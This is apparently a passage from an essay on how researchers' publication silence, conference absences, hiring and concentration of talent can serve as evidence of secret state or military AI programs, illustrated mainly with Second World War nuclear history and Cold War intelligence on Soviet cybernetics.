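# Personnel, Hiring and Publication Patterns as Evidence of Secret or Military AI Programs

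## How the behavior of researchers can reveal a secret program

A secret AI program is a state-directed effort, whose existence, purpose or scale the state hides, to develop or use artificial intelligence. It can be a laboratory unknown to outsiders or a military effort inside a well-known organization. Other governments may want to find such a program because they fear a rival's weapons, or because they want to check whether the other parties to an agreement limiting AI are complying. One way to look for a secret program is to watch how researchers behave.

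A secret program needs experts, and if experts are scarce, the state has to draw them from a small group of people who already have public working lives. They publish papers, speak at conferences, change employers and keep profiles online. Secrecy limits what they may say and where they may go, so someone who knew the old pattern can notice the change without knowing anything about the project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that Western papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. The same year, Time magazine reported poorly attended scientific meetings, evasive research reports and a halt in the exploration of the atom.

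AI seems to meet the condition of scarcity, at least for now. Scher (2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a study of how governments could check a ban on such research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, says that a determined intelligence community would most likely notice a large effort with many researchers and chips. This judgment applies to large efforts and is not settled. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the size of the risk from secret projects, and what governments could do to detect them, among its open research questions.

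Data centers are the more obvious thing to look for because they are large and draw a lot of power, but AI research can require much less hardware. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The people involved may still be visible when the hardware is not. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that developers would probably need many accomplices even if they spread training over thousands of consumer machines. Automation would weaken this kind of evidence, because AI systems don't leave signs such as an absence from conferences. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement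 takes effect.

### What the observer might be looking for

"Is there a secret program?" is too loose a question, because quite different arrangements could lie behind it.

When a state sets up a new secret laboratory, it takes people out of their old posts and gathers them somewhere else. Their employer, address and output all change within a short time, so this arrangement should leave the clearest traces of any in public records.

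A military project inside a university leaves fewer signs in researchers' behavior than one at a closed site. The professor keeps her office, title and students, and may keep publishing on other topics, so her total output hardly falls and only one topic disappears. The United States ran much of its wartime research on campuses through the Office of Scientific Research and Development. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the office tried to avoid top-secret assignments, particularly in universities, because the handling rules were so rigid. Most of its projects were classified at lower levels. An observer who looked only for researchers moving to closed sites would have missed this campus work.

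A state may also quietly start directing a company. The employees can stay in their jobs, and if the company published little before, there is little publishing to stop. The change in who sets the goals might be partly visible in job advertisements that ask for a security clearance or in the departure of staff who object, but it might not be.

A company may also withhold papers only to keep commercial secrets from competitors. This is not a secret program in the sense used here, but from outside the company can look very much like one under state direction. Any method that treats a lack of publications as evidence has to account for such cases.

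Scher similarly sorts possible violators of an agreement into covert national projects, established companies that mostly obey the law, and rogue academics with few resources. These categories affect what an observer does next, because inspectors can ask to interview an organization's staff only if they know it exists. The hard part with an unknown organization is discovering it, and researchers' behavior is most useful as evidence for that.

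### Four indicators

An indicator is an observable change that is more likely if a secret program exists than if it does not. Four kinds of indicator concern researchers, and for each it helps to separate what the observer sees from what the observer infers.

Publication patterns are the oldest form of this evidence. Observers look for publication silence, which occurs when a person, a group or a topic appears in the open literature less often than before. They infer that the work continues but that somebody has forbidden the researchers to report it. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, authors and citations, can measure the silence but cannot show whether such an order caused it. Intelligence services have long collected the raw material for this kind of analysis. The CIA began screening Soviet scientific periodicals in April 1956, as Bagnall recounts in *The Exploitation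 of Russian Scientific Literature for Intelligence Purposes*, an article in the agency's in-house journal. Twice a month it issued a digest of research results and news of personnel and organizations. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, also collects and analyzes open scientific literature, and Scher thinks the practice would transfer easily to published AI research.

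Changes in conference attendance and travel are another indicator. A researcher's name may be missing from a program, a talk may be withdrawn, or a regular guest may stop coming. An observer may infer that the state now considers what this person knows too sensitive to take abroad. A single absence is very weak evidence, since people skip conferences for many reasons. It is more suggestive when a whole group stays away at once.

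Hiring and job moves show a team forming, whereas missing papers and missing travelers show restrictions on people who may have joined long before. An observer who sees job advertisements, edited profiles, and departures with no stated destination can infer that somebody is building something, and the mix of skills may hint at what it is. A recruitment drive can also be visible early, while the publication record still looks normal, because papers that researchers finished before moving may keep appearing for months afterward.

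Talent concentration is the gathering of a large share of a field's leading researchers in a few organizations or places. Observers may infer from it that someone with money or authority has made the work a priority. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts hundreds to thousands of experts able to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and proposes measures to confirm that they are not working on covert national projects. In AI, though, concentration by itself is weak evidence of a secret program, because researchers go where the pay and the computers are, and a handful of companies have most of both.

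### When silence counts as evidence

People are rightly wary of drawing conclusions from an absence, such as missing papers. Historians have long faced the same problem when a chronicler fails to mention an event. The philosopher Timothy McGrew broke the problem into three probabilities, which Milstead sets out in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*. They are the probability that the author would have noticed the event if it had happened, that he would have recorded it if he had noticed it, and that the record would have survived and reached us. Their product approximates the chance that we would have a record if the event were real.

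The same scheme applies to a researcher who has stopped publishing. If she were still doing open research as before, the observer would see a paper only if she had a result worth reporting by now, she published it, and the observer came across it. If each of these steps has a probability of 0.9, the chance of seeing a paper is about 0.73, and an observer who began at 50 percent should become 79 percent confident that she has stopped doing open research. If each probability is 0.67, the same silence raises the observer's confidence from 50 percent to a little under 60 percent. Both results assume that silence is practically certain if she has stopped. A year without a paper is therefore informative when the researcher used to publish every month, but it is almost no evidence when she is a doctoral student.

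Milstead's own case concerns what one ancient writer failed to report about the works of another. Either writer might have missed or omitted something, so there are six probabilities to multiply instead of three, and each has to be about 0.95 to give about the same product as three probabilities of 0.9. An observer who consults a bibliographic database instead of the journals faces a similar problem, because the researcher must have published the paper and the database must include it.

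The holdings of databases and libraries also change. Bagnall reports that American intelligence had access to 87 Soviet scientific journals in 1952, 165 in 1954 and 328 in 1956, as Moscow released more of its literature. Anyone counting Soviet papers in Washington would have seen a surge even if Soviet laboratories had produced no more research than before. An observer needs a baseline, the rate at which something happens when there is no secret program, and the baseline for papers reaching Washington changed with Soviet censorship.

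All this shows only that the researcher has stopped doing open research. It points to a secret program only if innocent causes are rarer than the suspected one. She may have fallen ill, become a dean, or joined a company that does not let her publish. Even a silence imposed by a government can be a false positive, an alarm raised by an innocent cause. In August 1982, Defense Department officials ordered Hajime Sakai, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts, not to present two papers at a conference in San Diego. *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear* (Ackland and Atlas, 1982), a Chicago Tribune report, noted that the government had funded his atmospheric research but had not classified it. A foreign observer who concluded that Washington had silenced a physicist would have been right, but would have had no grounds for inferring a hidden program, because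 the order reflected only nervousness about exports of knowledge.

A suspicious observer is prone to the opposite mistake of treating every finding as evidence of a secret program. Clark's *Scientific and Technical Intelligence Analysis*, written for the same CIA journal in the 1970s, describes an imaginary officer who decides that the Soviets have bugged an auditorium. When a search and an electronic sweep both find nothing, the officer announces that the Soviets have developed an unsweepable bug. An observer of AI research makes the same mistake by taking a researcher's silence as a sign of secret work and her next paper as a cover story. If silence makes a secret program more likely, continued publication must make it less likely, though perhaps only slightly.

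Clark also maintains that a lack of information about a foreign development cannot show that the development does not exist. That seems correct if showing means proving, but a lack of information can still make a program less likely. If a program of a certain size would very likely have taken well-known researchers out of public view, and all of them are still giving talks, the estimated probability of a program that size should fall. The same evidence should hardly change the estimate for a program of twenty unknown engineers.

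### How much a sign should change the estimate

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, makes these judgments explicit. CIA analysts tried it out in the 1960s and 1970s in the form that suits the problem best:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. An observer multiplies the prior odds, held before seeing the evidence, by the likelihood ratio to get the posterior odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a program exists, divided by its probability if none exists. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, calls evidence diagnostic when those two probabilities differ. His analysts judged only the ratio and left the multiplication to a machine. To judge the ratio, they had to imagine each hypothesis true in turn, whereas people usually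 ask whether the news fits the theory they already have.

Suppose an observer puts the odds that a country has a secret program at 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 percent. One of the country's best-known AI researchers then publishes nothing for a year. The observer estimates the chance of this at 30 percent if there is a program and 10 percent if there is none, a likelihood ratio of 3. The posterior odds are therefore 3 to 10, a probability of about 23 percent, so it is still much more likely that there is no program.

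If companies became more secretive, 30 percent of such researchers might go quiet for a year whether or not the state had a secret program. The ratio would then be 30 divided by 30, or 1, so the odds would stay at 1 to 10 and a researcher's silence would no longer be evidence of a program.

Zlotnick shows how a likelihood ratio can fall toward 1 while events seem to grow more alarming. Suppose a great power threatens a small neighbor and then moves troops to the border. By then, an analyst who doubts an invasion thinks the great power is applying heavy pressure short of war, not that nothing is going on. Troops at the border are almost as likely in that case as before an invasion, so they are weak evidence of one, even if they look like a plain warning in hindsight. Similarly, "no program" can mean either that nothing is being hidden or that a company is hiding its methods from competitors.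 If the observer already knows that the company guards its methods, one more missing paper hardly helps to show whether the state has taken charge of it.

The prior odds deserve as much suspicion as the ratio. In *A Theorem for Prediction*, an earlier article about a CIA test on the Cuban missile crisis, Zlotnick warned that when there are few separate pieces of evidence, the prior odds largely determine the answer and may rest more on intuition than on evidence. He thought an analyst in such a case might be able to do no more than report how far the evidence had shifted the odds.

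### An AI "Manhattan Project" seen from outside

In 2019 participants in an online forum discussed what signs there would be if a government started an AI equivalent of the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb. One participant answered that prominent experts would suddenly lower their profile or drop out of public view as the project recruited them. The participant suggested tracking researchers' employers, publications and conference attendance, but expected the cover-up to be good enough that a layman would see no obvious signs.

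Another participant objected that a government could hide the work inside a public project. If it announced a moon base or a mission to Mars, nobody would wonder why it was hiring experts in robotics and AI. This objection weakens two of the indicators, job moves and talent concentration. With a public reason for the hiring, both become nearly as likely without a secret program as with one, so their likelihood ratios fall toward 1. The objection weakens the evidence from publication silence less, because engineers on a civilian space mission would normally publish papers and go to conferences. The cover would hold only if the hidden team did so too, or if the mission had some excuse for keeping quiet.

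Somebody else doubted that tracking researchers openly was useful, since the government would notice the tracking website and change its behavior. For instance, it could let its recruits keep publishing harmless work, though this would take some of their time. The participants also disagreed about size. One thought that a project the size of the Manhattan Project could stay hidden from the public for quite a while, but almost certainly not from other interested states for very long. Another asked about a small, slow project, which might achieve less but would be easier to conceal.

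The discussion also raised a doubt about the historical comparison. During the Second World War, physicists' work for the military was not much of a secret, because nearly everyone was expected to contribute and many scientists had left their usual work for radar or codebreaking. The government had to hide which physicists were building a bomb. A state that withdrew its leading AI researchers from public life in peacetime could not explain their absence by a general war effort.

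## What physicists' silence revealed during the Second World War

Western papers on fission had stopped appearing about two years before Flerov noticed. American physicists chose to withhold their work while their country was still neutral, when there was hardly a bomb program to hide.

### How physicists stopped publishing

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus such as that of uranium, in Germany in December 1938. If a neutron splits a nucleus and the split releases more than one new neutron, those neutrons can split more nuclei and may start a chain reaction. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. According to the historian Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard suggested in 1935 that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share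 dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought the reaction he had in mind was unworkable and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

Szilard tried again after the discovery of fission. On 2 February 1939 he wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris group he believed was working on the subject. He warned that bombs might become possible and said he would cable if his American colleagues agreed to hold back their results. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered the same suggestion with "Nuts!" Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot and didn't mention secrecy. Weeks went by without a cable, and in March the French group reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

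The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then talked a reluctant Fermi into asking the journal to wait. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, another émigré, cabled Paris to propose that authors keep submitting papers, so that the journals could certify who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted that the secret could be kept but went along.

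Joliot refused, cabling on 7 April that his opinion was "to publish now". He disliked secrecy on principle, and his group could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia physics community. If others published first, the French might also lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. And they had read an American press release that wrongly credited the Washington group with their discovery, so the secret seemed to be out already. On 7 April they also sent ​*Nature* an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, which the journal printed on 22 April. The paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to alert their governments.

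When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany began withholding fission papers, while Americans went on publishing almost as before. The US government had set up a committee on uranium, but it did very little. At a meeting in April 1940, the only answer Szilard got was an admiral's suggestion that the physicists might censor themselves.

In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin became chairman of a small subcommittee on uranium under the National Academy of Sciences and, on his own initiative, began asking journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee circulated the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and showed the sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors he expected to publish everything eventually, with its original date, which partly addressed the worry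 about who would get credit for a discovery. Within a few weeks his committee controlled what was published on fission in the United States, and Weart stresses that the government had no part in it.

The fate of individual papers shows how uneven the withholding was before Breit's committee took over:

| Result | Date | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons | March 1939 | *Nature* printed the French paper, and the *Physical Review* printed Columbia's after Joliot's refusal |
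| Each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5) | April 1939 | *Nature* printed it |
| A nuclear reactor could probably work | February 1940 | Szilard asked the *Physical Review* to delay it |
| How uranium absorbs neutrons, a doctoral thesis by Herbert Anderson | April 1940 | Anderson held it back when it was already in proof |
| Carbon absorbs almost no neutrons | Spring 1940 | Fermi kept it secret, against his principles, at a senior colleague's request |
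| A reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element suitable for bombs (plutonium) | May 1940 | Louis Turner of Princeton held it back at Szilard's urging |
| Neutrons turn uranium into neptunium, the first step toward plutonium | June 1940 | The *Physical Review* printed it |

Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley published their neptunium paper because they had not seen its connection to fission. Protests against the paper came from as far away as Britain and helped Breit's cause.

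The carbon result may have mattered most. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. German scientists measured carbon later in 1940, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Withholding papers therefore protected at least one valuable result, although anyone could see the gap it left in the journals.

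### Who noticed

Some Americans noticed the silence well before Flerov did. In July 1941 John W. Campbell, who edited the science fiction magazine *Astounding*, wrote an article on radioactive weapons for a popular picture magazine. *Death dust, 1941* (Wellerstein, 2014) describes how Campbell pointed out that American scientists had stopped talking about fission after a few years of excitement. Campbell added that Hitler and Mussolini had driven much of the world's talent in theoretical physics to America. He named Harold Urey and Ernest Lawrence as men trying to harness atomic energy, and both were. Wellerstein considers this a good guess, since anyone choosing two likely physicists would have chosen those two. Campbell also wrongly placed Bohr in Princeton when Bohr was in occupied Denmark.

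Campbell had more to go on than the physicists' silence. In a letter that a reader quotes below Wellerstein's article, he mentions spending half a day with Columbia's nuclear researchers in January 1940. But other journalists also noticed the change. According to *Beyond "Deadline"* (New York Review of Science Fiction, 2017), the president of the National Association of Science Writers complained in the New York Times in August 1941 that "no scientist dares discuss what he is doing".

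A better-known but poorly sourced story has Campbell discovering the bomb project during the war because so many subscribers changed their address to Los Alamos. If true, it would be a good example of evidence from personnel movements. *John W. Campbell and his Los Alamos Subscribers*, an online search, found no wartime record of it. It did find a 1949 magazine article mentioning exceptionally large newsstand sales at Oak Ridge, the project's uranium plant in Tennessee, and a 1974 lecture in which Isaac Asimov told a version about newsstands. The Los Alamos version is also doubtful because residents received their mail at an undercover box number in Santa Fe, as Linn's Stamp News explains. The story may have grown out of something Campbell said after the war about his sales.

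Campbell's 1941 writing shows that he believed the government was vigorously backing the search for atomic power. Yet that April James Conant, one of the government's senior science advisers, had written that the country was probably already doing all the uranium work that its prospects justified, and he didn't want too many able people committed to it. The physicists had stopped publishing on fission because they feared a German bomb, and for more than a year their silence concealed a modest research effort. The journals' coverage of fission looked much the same in early 1941 and late 1942, but a reader who inferred a crash program from it would have been wrong at the first date and right at the second.

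Flerov could test the silence better than most readers because he could look for responses to his own work. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered spontaneous fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits without being hit by a neutron. Their instrument kept registering fissions after they removed the neutron source. The *Physical Review* printed their note that year, and Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, describes it as a paper of direct interest to hundreds of working nuclear physicists. In 1942 Flerov, by then in the Soviet air force, got hold of recent foreign journals and found no papers on fission and no citations of his note.

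The missing citations seem to me the stronger part of this evidence, because the general move into war research could explain a shortage of papers, and American science had by then become less open. Time reported during the war that the National Academy of Sciences had publicly announced voluntary censorship of all scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. Still, a surprising discovery in the most exciting part of physics ought to have drawn at least one attempt to repeat it or explain it away, and the gap opened in mid-1940, a year and a half before the United States entered the war.

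Flerov wrote to Igor Kurchatov, under whom he had worked in Leningrad, and enclosed pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When Kurchatov didn't reply, Flerov wrote to Stalin. He proposed a meeting on nuclear research and warned that once the West had a bomb, there would be no time to decide whose fault it was that the Soviet Union had dropped the work. *Georgy Flerov*, a biography by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter.

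### How much the letter mattered in Moscow

Soviet officials had already encountered the idea of a uranium bomb by 1942. In February 1941 the Kharkov physicist Viktor Maslov wrote to the People's Commissar of Defence that one type of uranium would very likely make a powerful explosive, and asked for a special laboratory (*Letter from V.A. Maslov*, 1941). The Radium Institute reviewed his group's proposals that April and concluded that practical use of fission energy was a more or less distant prospect (*Conclusion of the Radium Institute of the Academy of Sciences*, 1941, published by the Wilson Center Digital Archive).

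Soviet intelligence also had much stronger evidence than the gap in the journals. In September 1941 a spy in London confirmed that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to a Carnegie Corporation of New York account (1995) that draws on the historian David Holloway. In October the British government's secret scientific assessment, the MAUD report, reached Moscow. It estimated that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium and take a few years to build. Holloway says in an interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History (*David Holloway's Interview*, 2018) that Soviet officials did nothing with the report. The German army was driving toward Moscow, and a weapon that might exist in three years was not the most urgent concern. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, also distrusted the material because it seemed too good. According to History Today's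 *Radioactive Leak*, he suspected that the British and Americans wanted to lure the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end.

In Holloway's account, a different kind of information, about German work on a bomb, prompted action after reaching Stalin by another route. The physicist Abram Ioffe drafted a directive for a project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible, and Stalin signed it on 28 September 1942. A review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books adds that officials consulted several scientists beforehand without telling them about the intelligence. Kurchatov, who took charge of the project, first saw the MAUD report that October or November.

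Some Russian accounts give the decisive role in starting the Soviet nuclear project to a letter Flerov sent to Sergei Kaftanov, who oversaw science for the State Defense Committee. An archivist's note to a later letter from Kurchatov to Beria says that Stalin acted after prodding from both his own scientists and his intelligence services, and Flerov was certainly one of those scientists. But spies had already told the leadership the same thing in far more detail, and the decision followed news about Germany. I would guess that he helped keep physicists interested in the subject and that the government would have started a small project at about the same time without him. The army released him for nuclear research in 1943, and Scientific Russia's biography of him connects his release to intelligence that had confirmed the Western work.

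His observation might have eased some of Beria's fear that the spies in London were passing on a deception. The gap in American journals did not depend on those spies, and British intelligence could hardly have arranged it to deceive Beria. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone in Moscow connected the gap with the spies' reports.

The 1942 decision was also small in scale. As late as May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Stalin turned the work into a crash program only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima.

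(Holloway mentions one more way in which an open paper helped the Soviet side. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Birmingham, had published a method for calculating critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, and had wondered at the time whether he should. Two Soviet physicists used it in 1941 to estimate that a bomb would need 10 kilograms of material. They never published the result, because the German invasion intervened.)

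### Reading German lecture lists

Peierls also applied this kind of reasoning to Germany. Early in the war, British intelligence asked him, through an intermediary, how to find out what the Germans were doing about atomic energy. In the American Institute of Physics recording *Rudolf Peierls talks about working with intelligence officers*, he recalls advising them to check whether certain physicists were away from their universities or had many visitors. He sent a list of names that began with Werner Heisenberg. The officers replied that this was peculiar, because Heisenberg had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and they had no record of him ever leaving Britain. Peierls was horrified and decided to do some intelligence work himself.

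Peierls used a source that any physics library might have held, the journal *Physikalische Zeitschrift*, which each semester printed the physics lectures on offer at every German university. He thought the lists hard to fake, because people at a university would notice if it advertised lectures by somebody who wasn't there. The lists showed practically all German physicists in their normal places, lecturing on their normal subjects. A similar list for Britain or the United States would have looked very different, he says, and not only because of atomic energy.

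Peierls followed up the exceptions. Heisenberg, who taught in Leipzig, was not lecturing. A student there published what was obviously a thesis and thanked another professor for his help, although the subject would have interested Heisenberg. Heisenberg did give a formal lecture in Vienna, but it contained nothing new. Peierls concluded that Heisenberg "was up to something". He also checked who was summarizing papers on nuclear physics and isotope separation for a German abstracting journal, and added their names to his list of people who were probably involved. His overall impression was of "some mild work going on, but no crash program".

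This was about right. Germany had a modest reactor research program, and Holloway has seen an estimate that about 1,000 people in all had some part in it.

The lecture lists were more informative than fission papers would have been. German and British physicists had both stopped publishing on fission in September 1939, so a count of papers would have shown silence in both countries and could not have distinguished a small program from a large one. The lists showed whether physicists had left their posts, as they would have for a large program. They suggested that Germany was unlikely to be attempting anything like the Manhattan Project, but they could not rule out a small bomb project inside the universities, which need not have changed the lists at all.

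### Why the fear lasted until late 1944

The Americans in charge of the bomb took much longer to relax. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, notes that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own and had started earlier. The assumption had some basis, since fission was a German discovery. HistoryNet cites Germany's quick rebuilding of a Norwegian heavy-water plant after Allied attacks as another reason for worry. Compton's fear also suited him, because he wanted the American program to go faster.

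The British had more intelligence, including reports from the chemist Paul Rosbaud, a spy at a German scientific publishing house. By the end of 1943 they had concluded that the German program was making no progress toward a bomb. They found it too easy to account for Heisenberg's movements, and they saw no sign of the industrial plants that a bomb would need. They told the Manhattan Project, whose head, General Leslie Groves, replied in January 1944 that the "indirect and negative evidence" supported the British view but that he could not treat it as final. The Germans reportedly had enough raw material, and their scientists had taken an early interest in the problem. He wanted both points explained first.

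I don't think Groves misread the evidence. He agreed that Germany was unlikely to use an atomic weapon, but even a small chance of an atomic bomb on London was intolerable, and he couldn't show that the British hadn't missed something. One can object that his standard was nearly impossible to meet. Wellerstein also suspects that uncertainty was convenient for Groves, because the possibility of a German bomb could justify almost anything. By then the Americans knew from experience how huge such a project had to be, and Wellerstein remarks in the comments below the article that one would have had to imagine the Germans performing miracles. Other officials were already changing their tone. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told congressmen in February 1944 that the country was probably in a race with the enemy, but in June he described the race in the past tense.

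The Alsos mission, a unit of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe to seize German documents, equipment and scientists, finally changed the Allies' view of German nuclear research. Personnel evidence helped the unit decide where to look. HistoryNet reports that the Nazis had put several leading scientists on the faculty of the University of Strasbourg and ordered new equipment there for nuclear research. The Concord Review's *A German Bomb* (2023) reports that clues from Paris and from the Philips factory in Eindhoven also pointed to Strasbourg. The team arrived in November 1944. Its main target, Heisenberg's close collaborator Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, was away in Germany but had left behind his papers, computations and correspondence.

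The physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who led the scientific side of the mission, concluded in late November that Germany had no atomic bomb and was "not likely to have one in a reasonable time". He drew on the documents, laboratory visits, interviews with scientists and tests of river water for radioactivity. His conclusion essentially confirmed what Peierls had inferred from the lecture lists years earlier. Groves still seems not to have been fully convinced until the Allies captured the German scientists and their materials in the spring of 1945.

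### Why Germany missed the American silence

German physicists could have made Flerov's observation, and at least one did notice the silence, if only in hindsight. After the war the British held ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall and secretly recorded their conversations. In one conversation, Hahn remarked that British and American journals had published no work on uranium fission since January 1940, though he thought a Russian paper on spontaneous fission had appeared. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, points out that Hahn was probably thinking of Flerov.

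The Germans' existing beliefs are part of the explanation. In 1942 they had decided that a bomb would take an immense effort and that neither the Americans nor anybody else was likely to succeed. They also thought their own uranium work was well ahead of everyone else's. Suppose the silence was ten times as likely if the Americans were building a bomb as if they were not. Someone like Flerov, who had sketched a bomb himself and might have started at even odds, would end up about 91 percent confident that they were building one. A German physicist who started at odds of 1 to 100 would end up at about 9 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how two competent readers of the same journals could both reason correctly and reach opposite conclusions, and if this explanation is right, the Germans' mistake was in their starting odds.

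The Germans' own secrecy may also have misled them. They too had stopped publishing on fission, and they were hiding modest reactor research. If they judged the Americans by their own example, they would have taken American silence as a sign of a similar program.

The people who might have put the evidence together were also poorly connected. Hahn, who knew the literature, had no real part in the military work. Heisenberg and Kurt Diebner ran separate research groups. Walter Gerlach, an administrator, said at Farm Hall that all the information the Germans got about enemy work was "absurd". A contact in Switzerland once told Heisenberg that the Americans had built a new heavy-water plant. The Manhattan Project did build several, but they were a sideline.

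Heavy water comes up again in a list of questions that German intelligence sent to an agent in the United States whom the FBI controlled. J. Edgar Hoover passed the list on to the White House in February 1945. The Germans asked where the Americans were producing heavy water and what protection their uranium laboratories used, but they asked nothing about enriching uranium. By that time the United States had built industrial reactors that used carbon. Whoever wrote the questions apparently still did not know the result that Fermi had reluctantly kept to himself in 1940.

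Groves did worry that the Germans would notice something missing. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Groves's biographer Stan Norris says the Americans captured some German agents in 1944 and wanted to use them to send Berlin a false message. The security staff proposed to report that nobody was working on atomic energy. Groves overruled them and had the message name certain people at certain universities who had nothing to do with the project, because he thought the Germans would more readily believe in a small academic effort than in none. Wellerstein replies that a well-coordinated opponent should have asked where Fermi was. The Germans could have seen through the message with the sort of list that Peierls had drawn up for Germany.

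The Germans may have known more than they appeared to. Diebner said almost nothing in the recorded discussion of Hiroshima, and some of the scientists probably suspected that the British were listening. German intelligence may also have had a little information that never reached the physicists, as happened for a year in Moscow.

### What made the signal strong

Nuclear physics in 1940 was a small field and unusually easy to watch. When the French measured the neutrons from fission in 1939, only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment, though the French imagined competitors everywhere. Nearly all important American physics papers went through a single editor's office. A reader like Flerov therefore knew roughly who should have responded to his discovery and in which journals. The field's small size also explains how Breit could stop publication on a whole subject with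 a few letters, which left a much clearer gap in the journals than a partial ban would have.

Physicists also published quickly and cared strongly about publishing. *Nature* printed Joliot's neutron estimate fifteen days after he sent it. Fermi regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, and Szilard thought young physicists who held back their papers were sacrificing so much that they should receive extra pay. Even a few months without papers therefore needed an explanation, though nobody would have noticed such a gap in a field where results take years to appear.

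The silence was also easier to notice because it covered one subject, the most exciting one in physics. Fission had filled the journals and newspapers in 1939, and it disappeared from them while the United States was still at peace and its physicists were still publishing on other subjects. If they had instead published a little less about everything, the change would have been hard to see and easy to attribute to the war.

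Finally, physicists stood to make little money from keeping quiet. When Szilard patented his ideas in the 1930s to control them, British colleagues suspected him of wanting to profit, which they thought improper for a scientist. Joliot's group did hope to profit from nuclear power, but this gave them a reason to publish, because being first would help them raise funds. An observer in 1940 could therefore largely disregard commercial secrecy as a cause of the silence, which nobody watching an AI company today can do.

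## Successes, misses and false alarms since 1945

Flerov and Peierls worked almost alone, with whatever journals they could get. After the war, intelligence services read far more foreign science and could compare it with satellite pictures and the opinions of expert panels. They still made large mistakes. American analysts misread openly published Soviet research in two well-documented false alarms. Iraq, which did have a bomb program, sent people from it to a scientific conference when one might have expected it to keep them at home.

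### Soviet cybernetics and artificial intelligence

In 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The Soviet press attacked it in the early 1950s as a pseudo-science. After Stalin's death it became respectable and then fashionable, and in 1961 the Communist Party's new program listed it among the sciences that would help build communism. Enthusiasts wanted to link regional computer centers into a national network that would manage the whole economy.

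The CIA set up a special branch to study the threat from Soviet cybernetics, according to Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009). On 15 October 1962 the branch's leading specialist, John J. Ford, was briefing Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other officials when news of Soviet missiles in Cuba broke up the meeting. Five days later, the presidential aide Arthur Schlesinger wrote to Kennedy that the Soviet Union might have whole industries run by self-teaching computers by 1970. He concluded that "we are finished" if America went on neglecting cybernetics.

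The CIA (1964) assessment of Soviet artificial intelligence research relied mainly on open literature available by May of that year, most of it written by Soviet scientists. Its analysts judged the work about as advanced as America's and expected it to progress at least as fast as the West's. They noted that high-caliber scientists were doing the research and teaching it to students. Soviet scientists also discussed the subject in print with unusual freedom, which the analysts took as a sign of its importance to the regime.

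That last inference is the reverse of Flerov's, but it isn't absurd. In a country with censors, permission to argue in public about whether a machine can think was some evidence of official attitudes, and this was the liveliest question at a 1962 Moscow conference attended by about 1,000 specialists. But the permission showed only that officials tolerated the research and perhaps liked it, while the analysts concluded that the state was backing it heavily.

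The analysts' assessment of Soviet theory may well have been fair. They acknowledged that Soviet work on planning and induction was at a very early stage, and Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, notes that the research they described resembled today's in its goals and techniques, though not in sophistication. One Soviet system learned from examples to judge the severity of burns. The analysts had less basis for predicting that Soviet engineers would probably be able to build the equipment once theories became designs. Scientific papers gave little support for that prediction, and the country was desperately short of computers.

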